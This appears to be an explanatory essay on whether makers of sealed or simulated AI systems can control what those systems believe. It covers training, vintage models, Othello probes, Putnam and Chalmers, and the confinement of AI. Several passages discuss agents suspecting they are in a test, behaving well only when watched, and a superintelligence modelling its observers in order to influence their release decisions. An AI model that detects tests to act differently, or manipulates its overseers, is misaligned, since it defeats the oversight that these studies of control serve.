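# Whether designers can control what a sealed AI system takes to be real

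## Sealed AI systems and the argument that their makers decide what they believe

A sealed AI system receives no information except what its makers put into its training data or its simulated environment. Training data is the text, images, recordings or simulated experience from which a system learns. A simulated environment is a computer-generated world in which an AI agent perceives, acts and learns. If the makers control everything that goes in, they would appear to decide everything the system believes about the world and its own situation, including what it judges to be real, fictional or staged. Here, a model believes a claim if it consistently acts and reasons as if the claim were true, whether or not the model is conscious.

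The Polish writer Stanisław Lem described such systems long before anyone could build one. His short story about a Professor Corcoran first appeared in the 1961 collection *Księga robotów*, according to the online book catalogue BookBrainz's entry *I (Profesor Corcoran)*. The narrator, the space traveller Ijon Tichy, visits Corcoran's run-down laboratory and finds a dozen or so iron chests, each holding an electronic brain. Corcoran has wired the brains to a slowly turning drum about three metres across, which supplies the signals a human brain would get from eyes, ears and skin. Tapes in the drum hold the electrical stimuli for everything a person might meet in an eventful life. One brain believes it is a red-haired girl of seventeen. Another believes it is a scientist, going blind, who has almost finished a theory of gravity for a world that ends at the drum's steel walls.

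The tapes run side by side instead of playing from start to finish like a gramophone record. A selector picks among them partly by chance, and what a brain does shifts its pick-ups from one tape to another. If the scientist wants company, he can leave his garden and find someone to talk to. Tichy asks how the brains can fail to notice that they are iron chests, and Corcoran answers that Tichy does not notice his own atoms. Tichy objects that he knows about his atoms from physics. Corcoran replies that the scientist has physics too, with a laboratory and a telescope, all on the tapes. The critic Jerzy Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, concludes that the inhabitant of such a box has no practical way to test what he is.

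Two complications in Lem's story matter for real systems. The first is a chest that sits on a shelf apart from the rest. Draughts in the laboratory sometimes push wires together, and now and then an ant gets into the drum. The brain in this chest, who is a man in his own world, has paid attention to the odd events that result. He explains telepathy as a short circuit between two chests, and clairvoyance as a pick-up that has jumped to the wrong tape. He has concluded that he is an iron box in a dusty old laboratory. He is right, and his belief will soon put him in his world's madhouse. Jarzębski's reading barely survives, because the madman has guessed the truth but still cannot check it. The second complication is Tichy's remark that Corcoran supplies only raw material, and that what a mind makes of it is the mind's own. Corcoran drily agrees.

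### How a system learns from data

Lem never explains how the brains got their beliefs. For present-day AI, the process is well known in outline. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that usually start at random values. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. A training program repeatedly adjusts all of these numbers until the model's outputs fit the data, and nobody enters a belief into any of them directly.

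For a language model the first and longest stage is pre-training. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in order. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and x_t for the token at position t. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to what actually followed. For each parameter the program works out which direction of change would reduce the loss, and it takes a small step that way:

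θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, and ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes that shows how the loss responds to each parameter. The program repeats this update over billions of tokens.

Suppose the training text contains many sentences that begin "The capital of France is". If nearly all of them continue with "Paris", training moves the parameters towards values that make "Paris" likely. If every document named Lyon instead, the same procedure would settle on Lyon just as easily, because the loss doesn't compare the text with France. The argument that makers decide what a system believes rests on this fact, which is why it deserves to be taken seriously.

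Developers usually follow pre-training with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. TypewriterLM's developers wanted a model that knew nothing from after 1913. The usual sources of example answers would have introduced modern information, so the developers took the answers directly from historical documents.

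In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions instead of predicting a fixed text. A scoring rule assigns rewards, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The system often acts in a simulated environment, such as a game, a physics simulator for a robot, or an imitation office network full of invented files. The makers write the rules of that environment and the scoring rule, but what the system experiences depends on what it does, much as with Corcoran's tapes. The makers therefore have not seen all of the training data in advance, even though their own software generates it.

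Outside information can also reach the model after training. Its parameters generally stay fixed, but it still processes whatever its users and tools supply, so a complete seal would have to cover those inputs too.

### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. Everything the system learns from comes from its makers.
2. What it learns from, together with a learning method that the makers also chose, fixes what it believes.
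3. The makers know what their data contains and what the system will learn from it.
4. The system will not later see through the picture it was given.

So the makers can decide what the system takes to be real.

Premise 1 is false of today's leading models, which are not sealed. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that their developers train them on enormous collections of web pages such as Common Crawl. The developers did not write these pages and have read hardly any of them. Some of the pages discuss AI systems and how people test them. Once in use, the models also search the web, open files and run programs. The argument therefore concerns systems that people could build, and a few that they have built. The nearest existing cases are probably vintage models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13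 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

On one reading, premise 2 is almost trivially true, because running the same learning method A on the same data D, with the same random choices s, produces the same parameters: θ = A(D, s). But the makers start from a picture of reality that they would like the system to hold and have to find data that will produce it, and the equation does not guarantee that such data exists. To take an extreme example, no body of text could train a language model to act and reason consistently as if there were no such thing as language. The argument therefore has a gap, because even if all four premises hold, the makers can choose only among the pictures that some possible data would produce. Tichy's remark about raw material raises another problem for premise 2, since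 two learners with different built-in leanings could draw different conclusions from the same set of tapes.

Without premise 3, the data might determine everything the system believes while its makers decide very little. Talkie's 260 billion tokens come to roughly 195 billion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need nearly 1,500 years to read them. Programs can search and filter that much text, but they find only what someone thought to look for, and Corcoran, for example, had not thought about ants.

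Premise 4 is the hardest to establish by testing because it is about the future. A system may hold its beliefs about reality for years without trouble and then, with more time or ability, notice that two of them are inconsistent.

Jacob Cannell makes the boldest recent statement of the argument in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), which proposes testing advanced AI agents inside simulated worlds. Cannell writes that a mind "absorbs only the patterns of the world it observes", and that a real agent's capability is "completely constrained by its training data". The second claim is about capability, and it supports the argument less than it may seem to, because an agent could know far too little to build a telescope and still suspect that someone had made the sky it sees.

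### Why some people want this control and others fear it

Cannell wants to seal AI systems in order to test them. An agent that thinks its life is a test, with a reward to follow, has a motive to behave well whatever its real aims are, so its good behaviour is very weak evidence of those aims. If the agent doesn't know anyone is watching, its choices are better evidence of what it would do when the stakes are real.

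Other people want to keep particular knowledge out of a system. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on models whose developers removed text about dual-use biology, which could serve medicine or weapons, before training. Historians and psychologists are interested in models trained only on text written up to a certain year, which might show something of how people reasoned then. *Time Machine Experiments* cites a proposal by Varnum and colleagues to use such models as stand-ins for populations that psychologists can no longer interview.

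The objections are at least as old as the proposals. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, a first version of the idea that Cannell posted in 2010, recommended raising AIs in a virtual world where they would believe themselves human, and would be rational to believe it. One reader pointed out that Cannell was suggesting "putting an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain", and Cannell admitted not having considered the moral side. Another asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult in the same way. Cannell replied that a prisoner who knows about the guards is a very different problem from one who does not know there is a prison. That is a fair answer to the worry that a clever AI would talk its way out, since it cannot plead with people it has never heard of. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the AI would notice flaws, since it could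 do that without speaking to its makers, as Corcoran's madman did.

Many people now take their facts from AI models, so anyone who could set a model's picture of reality at will would also have some influence over what those people believe. Lem's novel *Eden* (1959) takes place on a planet whose rulers nobody can identify. As Jarzębski describes it, they govern by distorting and blocking information, and they even remove phrases from the language, so that the failed products of a genetic experiment, whom the rulers have marked for death, are called merely "sick persons". Jarzębski reads the book as a warning to people on Earth. A widely used AI model would be a convenient tool for such rulers.

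### Total control and partial influence

People with these hopes and fears often conflate two claims, one much stronger than the other. Total control would mean that the makers can choose any picture of reality that data could convey, get the system to believe all of it, and keep the system believing it. Partial influence means that the makers can make some chosen beliefs more or less likely. Hardly anyone doubts partial influence, since that is more or less what training is. Problems arise when people present evidence of partial influence as evidence of total control.

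*Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models did badly on tests that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons, with no loss of general ability. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. This result is impressive and useful, but it demonstrates a durable gap in only one subject. Lacking a fact does not make a model believe a falsehood, much less let its makers decide what it believes about everything else.

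The makers of vintage models go further, because they shape a whole outlook. TypewriterLM's developers tested for this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and the results suggest that the intended cutoff does show in what such models know. Limiting the training data also works better than telling a present-day model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that such instructions do not reliably remove what the model learned about later years, especially when the later facts bear on a question only through cause and effect. For example, the crash of 1929 may affect a model's answer about a bank's prospects in 1928, even if the question never mentions the crash. Still, although TypewriterLM's developers chose the cutoff date, they did not choose what the newspapers of 1913 had printed or which of the many disagreeing authors the model would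 end up agreeing with.

A single failure shows that designers do not have total control over what a sealed system believes, but it is only weak evidence against partial influence. Although Corcoran's madman is right about the chests, his language, his memories and his idea of what a laboratory looks like all came from the drum.

Makers can have near-perfect influence over each of a system's beliefs and still have almost no chance of controlling all of them. Suppose they can instil any single belief with 99 per cent reliability, and the picture they want consists of a thousand separate beliefs. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting every belief right is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. This figure is only an illustration, because real beliefs are not independent. They support each other, which helps the makers, but the failure of one can also cause others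 to fail.

Most of the goals people have in mind require much less than total control over a system's beliefs. Keeping dangerous biology out of a model requires only a lasting gap in its knowledge. A tester like Cannell can let the agent be right or wrong about nearly everything, as long as it never suspects it is being tested. But that may be the hardest belief to control, because any flaw in the simulated world could be a clue.

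## What a machine's picture of reality is, and when it is false

A tester who hopes that an agent never suspects a test needs a way to find out what the agent suspects. The agent might call its life ordinary only because training rewarded that answer, so consistent behaviour is better evidence than a direct answer. A model that believes a certain bridge has collapsed should say so whatever the wording of the question. It should also send a lorry round by the next crossing, expect a queue at the ferry, and spot the mistake in a timetable that still runs buses over the bridge. A model that passes only the first of these tests has learned to say that the bridge has collapsed without believing it.

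Some people object that language models never have beliefs, only belief-like tendencies. The same model that gives the Earth's age as four and a half billion years will give it as six thousand when writing a sermon for a young-earth creationist. Human actors also say things they don't believe, but they have opinions of their own. A language model learned to continue text written by millions of people who disagreed with each other, and perhaps it has only the characters it can play. If so, nobody can say what the model believes without specifying which character it is playing.

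Whether an AI system believes something is partly a question of fact, and the answer differs from case to case. Some tendencies survive a change of wording, character and task, while others vanish as soon as a user pushes back. Researchers who plant false beliefs in models have developed ways to measure how deep each one goes. If a tendency survives all these changes and the pushback, refusing to call it a belief doesn't change how we should expect the system to behave. Otherwise, the objection that the system has no real belief is right, which is also a problem for its designers because they can't control a settled opinion it doesn't have.

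### Beliefs about the world, the system itself and what is staged

Suppose a model monitors an earth dam and can sound a siren in the village below. One night it receives a message that water is about to run over the top. A model with accurate beliefs would sound the siren, but any of three kinds of false belief would stop it from doing so.

The model may be wrong about the world. If its makers trained it on documents claiming that earth dams easily survive water running over them, it may correctly identify the dam it is watching and treat the message as genuine, but still have a false belief about how dams behave. It may instead be wrong about its own situation, which includes what it is, where it is and what the date is. For example, it may understand dams but believe it is the copy of the software that runs in the next valley, and so assume the message is about a different dam. Or it may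 be wrong about what is real, fictional or staged, as when it is right about dams and its own location but takes the message for part of a drill.

All three cases look the same from the village. An investigator could therefore learn very little about what the model believes from one silent night, and would have to vary the circumstances. Asking it to design a spillway would test its engineering knowledge, and sending it a message about the other valley's dam would test where it thinks it is.

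A maker could change any one of these beliefs and leave the others alone. A vintage model can be right about the motor cars of 1913 while wrongly supposing that it is still 1913. But the beliefs do influence each other. If a model has learned that companies test AI systems with staged emergencies, that true belief about the world makes it more likely to mistake a real flood for a drill.

### Looking for a world model inside a network

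Researchers can also look inside a network for a world model, an internal representation of how its environment works that it uses to predict or plan. As the network turns an input into an output, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. If it has a world model, these activations should carry information about the state of the environment. To check, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts a chosen fact about the environment from the activations.

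In the best-known example, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, written as squares (E3, D3, C4 and so on), with no board or rules. After training, the model's preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy.

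Memorising games could not explain this. The team trained another copy without any of the games that open on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games, and then tested it on those. It made illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, only computes weighted sums of the activations, and it was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent when the same kind of probe was applied to a network with random parameters. This is some evidence that the network represents the board, but Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, points out that a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the activations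 and compute the board itself. Researchers could then easily mistake the probe's computation for the network's.

To rule this out, the team changed the activations and watched what happened to the moves. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a black one:

x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x stands for the activations, α for the step size, and L for the gap between the probe's output and the board the experimenters want. This is the same gradient descent that trains a network, but applied to the activations instead of the parameters. The network then finished its computation. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, by Kenneth Li in The Gradient, reports that the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board with an average error of 0.12 squares. The method worked equally well for boards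 that no sequence of legal moves could produce. Li compares the network to a crow that listens to games through a window and tracks them with birdseed on the sill. If someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

Follow-up work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes do work if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board's layout. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello network as a compelling example of an internal model of something external. The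 network is also an early warning for anyone who wants to control what a system knows, because it learned the board from moves alone.

### Good predictions from the wrong picture

A network that predicts a world well need not have found the laws that govern it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on the motion of planets. Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shape of their orbits, which are ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

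F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's rules are enough to predict an orbit, but Newton's law also applies to problems that don't involve orbits.

The team simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws, converted the positions into 20 billion tokens, and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict what came next. The network's predictions had an R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, above 0.9999. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

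They then trained the network to predict the forces on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its answers were poor. They repeated this with thousands of other systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. From five samples, the program produced five different formulas. In one of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), the force doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on the answers of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

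By the standard of consistent behaviour, this network had no belief about gravitation, true or false, only habits that suited one task. Vafa and colleagues gave three general-purpose language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them. These models also mostly did badly, though all three could surely have recited Newton's law. However, the researchers did not tell the models in the prompt that the numbers were forces, and later models may well do better.

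Vafa and colleagues found a similar result when they trained networks on Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. When the networks got the board wrong, the wrong board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had recovered about as much of the board as they needed to choose legal moves. This does not contradict the earlier experiments, because a network can use its record of the board to choose legal moves and still, when it learns something new, treat positions that allow the same moves as the same.

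In a February 2026 reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the planetary failure to the design of the learner. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so when training began, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead, and added random noise to the inputs during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use the last 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

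The data followed Newton's law in both cases, but a single design choice made one network Keplerian and the other Newtonian. The Keplerian network also made more accurate long-range predictions, so a designer who simply kept the best performer would have discarded the Newtonian one. These results come from probes, however, and reading a force out of a network is easier than showing that the network would apply it to an unfamiliar problem, which is what Vafa tested.

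Agents that act can also succeed with a poor world model, although one theorem holds that sufficiently general agents must learn one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Situations that differ in the environment must never share an internal state, and predictions must agree with what the agent would find by acting:

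f̂(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}

z_t is the agent's internal state at time t, a_t is its action, and f̂ is its learned rule for what comes next. The two researchers tested three well-known designs on very simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents that learned from images scored well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one design that had learned about reward and choice of action, and planned with its predictions alone, its scores on the pendulum and the cart fell sharply. None of the designs solved the tasks by modelling the environment faithfully.

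The makers of a simulation may write its laws exactly and watch an agent master it, yet still not know what picture of reality the agent has formed. A high score is evidence that the agent can act successfully in the simulated world, which it could do without believing that world is real.

### When the inhabitant of a simulation is wrong

Suppose that the makers get past these difficulties, and the system does believe in the world they built. Most people would call it deceived, and their reasoning goes back to René Descartes. As Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, recounts, Descartes first considered that he might be dreaming, and then that all his conscious activity might be the work of a demon. The argument runs roughly as follows:

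1. A demon could give me exactly the experiences that I am having now.
2. So nothing in my experience rules the demon out.
3. If there is a demon, my ordinary beliefs about the world around me are false.
4. So I do not know that those beliefs are true.

The makers of a sealed system are in the demon's position. They know what they have connected the system to, so the first two premises don't worry them. Whether they are deceiving the system depends on premise 3.

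Hilary Putnam's answer begins with an ant. Putnam, in *Brains in a vat*, the first chapter of a 1981 book, imagines one crawling across sand and leaving, by pure chance, a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him or a picture of him. Looking like something is not enough to represent it. Putnam applies this to a brain in a vat, which a computer supplies with all its experiences. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* sets out, the brains have always been there, and the whole arrangement came about at random. This leaves nobody outside from whom they could have picked up a word. The argument then goes like this:

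1. A word refers to a thing only if its user has the right kind of causal connection with that thing.
2. Brains that have always been in vats have no such connection with real vats, only with the computer processes behind their experiences.
3. So when such a brain says "vat", it does not mean a real vat. At most it means a vat in the world of its experience.
4. It is not in a vat of that kind.
5. So when it says "I am a brain in a vat", it says something false.

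"I am a brain in a vat" is also false when someone outside a vat says it, so the sentence is false whoever says it. On this argument, Corcoran's madman was wrong after all, because his word "iron" means the iron on his tapes, and he isn't made of that.

Philosophers still dispute what this proves (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Brain in a Vat Argument*). A common complaint is that if meanings depend on causes that I can't inspect, I no longer know what my own words mean. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, thinks this complaint fails but finds other faults in Putnam's argument. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, offers a simpler way around the argument. He grants that "brain" and "vat" may be tied to the speaker's own world but points out that more general words are not. The madman would therefore be correct if he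 said, "What I perceive comes from an artificial system that someone designed."

Chalmers nevertheless agrees with Putnam that the inhabitants of a simulation are mostly right about their world, though he argues for it differently. He starts from three claims about our universe that nobody can rule out: that computation underlies physics, as physics underlies chemistry; that beings outside space and time created the physical world; and that our minds are outside physical space and interact with it. Each would be surprising, but none would mean that there are no chairs. Even if all three were true, and the creators had designed the computation to simulate a world, chairs would still exist, with an unexpected inner nature. Chalmers argues that someone who has always lived in a computer simulation is in exactly this situation, so their belief in chairs is true.

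The last step needs the most defense, because one can object that simulated physics isn't physics, just as a simulated storm isn't wet. Chalmers replies with two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie real physics. The second is that it doesn't matter how or why something runs that computation. Anyone who rejects either principle can keep premise 3 of the demon argument.

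Much also depends on what kind of simulation it is. Chalmers works through several, with quite different results.

| Simulation | What the inhabitant mostly gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A whole world, lived in from the start | Ordinary objects, past and present | At most, some ideas about the ultimate nature of things |
| A simulation entered recently, after a life outside | The past, and the world outside | Its present surroundings |
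| A new simulation whose inhabitant has ready-made memories | The present | The past |
| A small region only | What is nearby | What is far away |
| Large objects only, with no atoms underneath | Tables, trees and people | Physics at small scales |

In Chalmers's second case, someone who lived in Tucson until yesterday is now, without knowing it, on a simulated trip to Las Vegas. Their belief "I am in Las Vegas" is false, because their idea of Las Vegas comes from their life outside the simulation.

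The simulated environments that train today's agents fall mostly in the lower rows because they are small and new and contain no simulated atoms. Chalmers's optimistic conclusion applies in full only to a simulation of an entire world, which nobody has built.

### The objections to Chalmers

*The Simulation Hypothesis* (Chalmers, 2024) summarises three theses from Chalmers's book *Reality+* (2022): objects in a simulation are real, we cannot know that we are not in one, and life in one can be good. It also reports that Terry Horgan rejects the first. Horgan trusts the intuition behind Descartes's argument, that a brain in a vat is wrong about most things. *Illusory world skepticism* (Susan Schneider, 2024) also argues for scepticism. Chalmers had tried to dissolve Descartes's intuition in 2003, arguing that a person need not be in a dark room just because their brain is. If our minds were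 made of something nonphysical outside space, sunlight would never fall on them, but a person on a beach would still be right to think "I am out in the sun".

Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) accepts Chalmers's framework for the sake of argument but disputes its optimism. It argues that if we are in a simulation, there is a fair chance that it is small or brief, in which case many of the people and places we care about may not exist. Schwitzgebel puts the chance that we are in a simulation at 0.1 to 1 per cent, against Chalmers's "at least 25 percent or so". Chalmers concedes that the inhabitants of small simulations would be wrong about distant things. The two differ mainly on how likely such simulations are, which an AI developer can settle by looking at the software.

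Much of *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (Godfrey-Smith 2023) concerns whether we might be simulated. Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone would have a motive to simulate people in huge numbers, or that software could have experiences like ours, since fine details of timing and electrical rhythm in the brain may matter. Chalmers (2024) replies that even if we give only a 10 per cent chance that such minds are possible, and a 10 per cent chance that anyone makes many of them, there is still a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. In *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), Godfrey-Smith accepts the first figure but thinks the second is far too high. These doubts don't apply to sealed AI systems, because their makers have motives to simulate and have already built the simulations, and because belief in the behavioural sense doesn't require experience.

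Godfrey-Smith's remaining objection is that anyone who seriously suspects they live in a simulation should also suspect that their memories are fake and their general knowledge worthless, because the simulators could have tampered with both. Chalmers replies that a person who accepts that simulated things are real can suspect a simulation without doubting their memory. Godfrey-Smith agrees, but asks what reason they would have to trust memories controlled by hidden agents with unknown motives. Such tampering is a remote worry for a human being, but an AI system's makers really can alter its parameters or restart it from an earlier copy. Chalmers's argument may show that the system is right about the cup in front of it, but it doesn't show that the system's memories are accurate.

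### An agent from a block world looks at a forest

An agent might spend its whole training in a world of coloured cubes, where some of the cubes form brown columns with green cubes on top. Whenever one of these columns is in view, the environment supplies the word "tree". If the agent then says, "There are trees," it is wrong according to the demon argument, since nothing is there except numbers in a computer's memory. According to Putnam and Chalmers it is right, because its word "tree" has always meant those columns, never oaks, and the columns are there. The agent also correctly expects that, in its world, the rest of a column will stay up if it knocks out the lowest brown cube.

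Now the makers connect the agent to a camera in a real forest without telling it. It looks at the oaks and again says, "There are trees." Chalmers's Las Vegas case suggests that this sentence, which was true in the simulation, is now false. The agent's word "trees" would still refer to the cube columns in the simulation where it learned the word, and the forest contains none.

That conclusion is open to doubt, because "tree" may mean, for this agent, only a tall thing with a green top that gets in the way, and then the sentence is true both times. Chalmers thinks that some words, such as "friend" and "action", keep their meaning from one world to another, while "hair" and "Tucson" do not. After a few years among oaks, the agent would presumably use "tree" to mean oaks.

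An AI agent's expectations can be checked without settling what its words mean. If the agent expects an oak to stay up after it has been sawn through, it is wrong, and somebody could get hurt. A designer who cares about safety should probably worry more about false expectations like this one than about what the agent's words refer to.

A language model in the same block world would be different because it learned "tree" from text by people who had seen trees, so the word plausibly means for it what it meant for them. If it takes the cube columns for the things those people wrote about, it is already mistaken before anyone connects a camera. Training on human text makes a system easier to deceive about a simulated world because it gives the system words for the world outside.

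Makers could therefore control nearly all of an agent's picture of reality without deceiving it. The agent is right about the cubes in its world even though its makers chose every one. They do deceive it if they lead it to believe that it is human, as Cannell's proposal would, or that its world extends for thousands of miles when the software stops at the next hill. An agent that has never considered whether anyone is watching it is ignorant but not mistaken, and Cannell's kind of test requires only that ignorance. But if it considers the question and concludes that nobody is watching, it is wrong. A theory of reference is unlikely to make that belief true, because "Somebody is watching me" seems to mean much the same in a world of cubes as in a forest.

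## What it takes to seal a learning system

People can watch an agent for years without its finding out, because watching takes information out of the agent's world and need not put any in. The word "sealed" covers both a barrier against information entering and a barrier against information leaving, which serve different purposes. A bank that runs a contractor's program on its customers' accounts needs the outward barrier, because it wants the program to read everything and pass on nothing. Computer scientists have worked on this barrier at least since Butler Lampson's 1973 work on the "confinement problem". In *The Singularity*, his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers counts that work among the forerunners of the debate about confining AI.

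Premise 1 of the argument, that everything the system learns from comes from its makers, concerns only the inward barrier. A prisoner with a radio receiver and no transmitter can still learn who won the election. Blocking a system's outputs affects what it believes only if those outputs would have led to new inputs.

A more exact definition uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be the system's final state, D everything that its makers deliberately supplied, and W some fact about the world outside. The system is sealed against W if

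I(S; W | D) = 0

In words, someone who already knows D can learn nothing more about W by examining the system. Sealing is defined for a particular W, so a system may be sealed against the election result but not against the temperature of the room. Information that D itself reveals doesn't break the seal. If the makers include a newspaper that reports the election result, the system can contain that result and still count as sealed against it, even if none of the makers read that page.

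### Chalmers's leakproof world

In 2010 Chalmers worked through what a complete seal would require. He was mainly worried about what very intelligent machines might do, so he began with the outward barrier. Machines with bodies would compete with people for space and energy, and could injure them. He proposed starting with agents in virtual worlds, where they could do as they liked without acting directly on our world, and where their makers could study them before giving them any access to it. Ideally such a world would be leakproof, so that nothing an inhabitant did could cause a leak. The world in the film *The Matrix* is not leakproof, because an inhabitant can get out by taking a red pill.

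Chalmers then argued that the makers of such a world could not both use it and keep it sealed. They gain nothing from it unless they look into it, and as soon as they look, information gets out and influences what they do next, including whether they give the inhabitants more access. A far more intelligent inhabitant that knew about human beings could influence that decision without talking to anyone, because human texts would be enough for it to model its observers' psychology and behave accordingly. So the makers must also stop information from leaking in, by not communicating with the inhabitants and by telling them nothing about people.

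This standard rules out every language model trained on human writing, even one running on a computer with no network connection. A system that meets it is also less useful, because an AI that knows nothing about human beings can't help cure their diseases.

For Chalmers, the inward barrier exists to protect the outward one. For designers who want to control a system's beliefs, the inward barrier matters in its own right, and observation is harmless as long as it changes nothing that goes in. That condition is hard to meet. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes a strict version, in which an outside observer judges the performance of an agent in a closed system, but the judgement can never feed back. The observer can watch passively, or test a copy of the agent without exposing the original to the test. Designers who act on the results by keeping one agent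 and deleting the rest send information back in. Choosing one agent out of 1,024 conveys at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, the information in ten yes-or-no answers, but this can add up over thousands of rounds of selection.

Chalmers pointed out that even if the makers of a world never communicate with its inhabitants, the inhabitants could draw conclusions from its design. He advised removing quirks and hints, but expected a superintelligence to find some that the makers had thought it couldn't. By a superintelligence he meant a system as far beyond the cleverest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He thought such a system might plan for the possibility that it had designers even if it found no sign of them. He concluded that a leakproof world is an unattainable ideal for a superintelligence. For earlier systems, around human level or somewhat above it, he thought an imperfect seal could reasonably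 give people at least some time to observe them, and was almost certainly safer than building the systems with bodies.

His remark about the bare possibility of designers is the strongest objection to the argument that makers decide what a system believes, because it applies even if the seal never leaks. A seal that limits the evidence reaching a system can't limit the hypotheses the system thinks of. An inhabitant of a flawless virtual world could still wonder, as Descartes did, whether someone was deceiving it. It needn't believe this, and with no evidence either way, a sensible inhabitant might give the idea little weight. But even if premise 1 holds perfectly, the system could be unsure of something its makers wanted it to be sure of.

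### Agents that would become dualists

Simulating a whole physical world, including the physics of its inhabitants' brains, would take enormous computing power. Chalmers describes an alternative that needs less, a world with simple physics where the inhabitants' minds run as separate programs. Many virtual worlds already work this way, with one program moving the objects and another controlling the characters.

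Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, had already argued that the inhabitants would discover laws of physics in their surroundings and ask whether the same laws governed their own thinking. The laws would not govern it. If the inhabitants looked inside their heads, they would "just find an empty box". They would probably conclude that their minds were not physical, as Descartes believed of ours. The philosopher Richard Brown later observed that this would hold even if the inhabitants weren't conscious. Chalmers agreed, and suggested the name "process dualism" for a view about only two kinds of process.

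These dualists would be right, because one set of processes runs their world and another, outside it, runs their minds. Nobody told them this, and the makers weren't careless, since they separated the two to save computing power. The makers could put imitation brains in the heads, but an injury to such a brain would then have to change its owner's thoughts in a suitable way, and getting that right would use up much of the computing power they had saved.

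### Heylighen's objection

Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, held that intelligence can't arise in a closed system because it needs rich interaction with an outside world. If so, nobody can use a seal to control what an intelligent system believes, because a sealed system won't become intelligent.

Chalmers replied that developers can give an AI a body and a culture too. They could put it in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural surroundings along with it. The simulation might take more resources, but he thought the rest of his argument would still hold.

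This answers the objection in its general form, because "outside" can mean outside the agent or outside the seal. An agent needs something that responds to what it does, but that can be another program in the same box. The clearest evidence is self-play, in which a program plays both sides of a game and learns from who wins. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Schaul cites, mastered chess, shogi and Go this way, starting with the rules but no human games to study.

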